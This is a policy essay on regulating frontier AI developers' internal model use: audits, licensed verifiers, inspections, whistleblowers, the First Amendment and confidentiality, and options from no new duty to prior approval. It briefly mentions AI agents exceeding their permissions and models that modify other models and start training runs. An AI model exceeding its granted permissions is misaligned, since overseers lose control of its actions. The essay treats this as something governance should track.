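Audits are the easiest to repeat every year, but auditors have little bargaining power. NPR describes a lopsided relationship between evaluators and the companies they assess. Auditors need data and computing power that the companies mostly control (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are also developing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

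Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in July 2026. It would require developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending to hire licensed verifiers. The verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework keeps catastrophic risk acceptable, including when staff use a model internally, whereas Illinois's audit checks only compliance. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a newsletter article by Amuse on X that criticizes the bill, warns that too few firms may qualify as verifiers and that the shortage may determine which developers can compete. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office examine the market for verifiers every year, which could reveal a shortage but would not fix it.

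Inspections do not depend on the developer's choice of auditor, but they need expert staff. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, doubts that the US government has enough. He writes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that staff at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026.

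Whistleblowers cost the state little and may know things that were never recorded. But they come forward unpredictably, and one engineer may see only a small part of a system. Kwon and Casper argue that no single checkpoint can capture the combined risk when a model can call other models, change their code and start training runs. An employee's tip is therefore most useful if an inspector can follow it up.

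### Public reports and the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts usually allow laws that require sellers to give buyers plain facts about a product, but they are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a controversial subject.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required large social media platforms to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The state's Attorney General would publish the reports. The court found that this probably forced companies to give opinions on contested political questions. It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and concluded that the reporting provisions were likely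 to fail. California settled the case in 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

xAI's challenge concerns AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026. Developers of generative AI available to Californians must publish a summary of their training data covering 12 topics, such as its sources and whether it includes personal information. xAI asked for an injunction, and Judge Bernal refused in early March 2026. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people to choose between AI models. He found nothing in the law's text to support xAI's claim that California was trying to influence the views its models express.

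The ruling was preliminary, and xAI appealed. California told the Ninth Circuit that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Weld, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, July 2026). The court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

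Even if California wins, the ruling may not help a law on internal systems. Judge Bernal relied on the interests of people choosing a product, and a model that only staff use has no customers. A state that wanted public reports on such a model would need another justification, such as the safety of people the model could harm.

A climate case suggests which disclosures courts might let states require. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that California can require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. It temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. By analogy, a requirement to report how many agents exceeded their permissions might be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a requirement to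 give the company's opinion of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe. The comparison is loose, and Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois.

### Whether confidentiality helps in court

A requirement to report confidentially is probably easier to defend in court than one to report publicly. The company does not have to address the public in words the state has chosen, and governments have long required businesses to give regulators information in confidence. The reports in *X Corp.* also went to a state official, but they were meant for publication, so the decision does not settle how a court would treat a requirement to file reports that stay secret.

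Confidentiality also weakens xAI's other main claim, that the state takes its property without compensation when it makes a trade secret public, because a secret that only a few officials know keeps most of its commercial value.

But confidentiality alone does not make a disclosure requirement lawful. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to disclose their major donors confidentially to the Attorney General, noting that the state rarely used the donor lists to investigate fraud. The case concerned freedom of association, so it is not a direct precedent for AI, but it suggests that a state should be able to show why it needs the information it collects. SB 53 could be vulnerable to a similar criticism because it does not require anyone to review the internal-use summaries. If a legislature gave officials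 a clear task to perform with the summaries, they would be more useful and the requirement would be easier to defend.

State laws face a separate objection under the Constitution's Commerce Clause. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that California's and New York's proposals impose large out-of-state costs that outweigh the local benefits. This argument supports leaving the subject to Congress and would not apply to a federal reporting duty.

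### Three positions on new duties

**No new duty.** AI Central's *Free to Build* finds that several American proposals of mid-2026 regulate how people use AI and leave its development to the builders. A White House order that June, for example, asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to models for up to 30 days before wider release. The best argument for waiting is that the technology may make any rule written now obsolete. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recognise this danger but weigh it against the danger of acting too late, and they favour laws that produce evidence for later decisions. If nobody has to report on internal systems, that evidence will come mainly from accidents and voluntary statements.

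Some groups wary of regulation accept part of this reasoning. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's October report on the three state laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That supports the general approach of the state laws, but not necessarily a longer list of questions about internal use.

One position is to require **confidential reports only**. ARI's quarterly filings on automated research are the most developed version, and the existing state summaries are a weaker one. This position avoids most of the harm from publication and is easier to defend in court. But the public must trust officials whose work it cannot see, so the position depends heavily on inspections or audits.

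Incident reporting has the best chance in Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs of very large majorities for mandatory incident reports to Congress and for whistleblower protection. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if they all voted in favour, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin does not include routine reports on internal use among these measures.

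Public reports and prior approval go beyond confidential reports in different ways. A public report lets customers, researchers and people at risk judge a company for themselves, but the objections about secrets and safeguards apply to it in full. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing a short summary alongside a confidential report, which leaves out some detail to avoid those objections.

Prior approval would let a government stop a model from being used at all. The Common Dreams article argues for licensing because nobody can repair a catastrophe afterwards. Ball opposes licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, arguing that AI's risks are too varied for one licensing body and that a licence would concentrate too much power. He would rather have private organisations verify safety claims. After the administration's interventions of June 2026, he complained that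 companies faced an approval system and that nobody, including the administration, knew its requirements.

Approval also requires an evaluator that can finish the work. Under OpenAI's federal plan, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but a developer could release a model anyway if the evaluation missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes in a critical commentary that CAISI's capacity would limit how strong this check could be.

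Requiring approval before use would also be harder for internal systems. Officials can review a released model before its release date, but internal use often starts gradually while engineers are still changing the model. If they changed it every week, a regulator would have to approve 52 versions a year or decide which changes were important enough to review. To decide that sensibly, officials would already need to be receiving reliable reports on what the model was doing.
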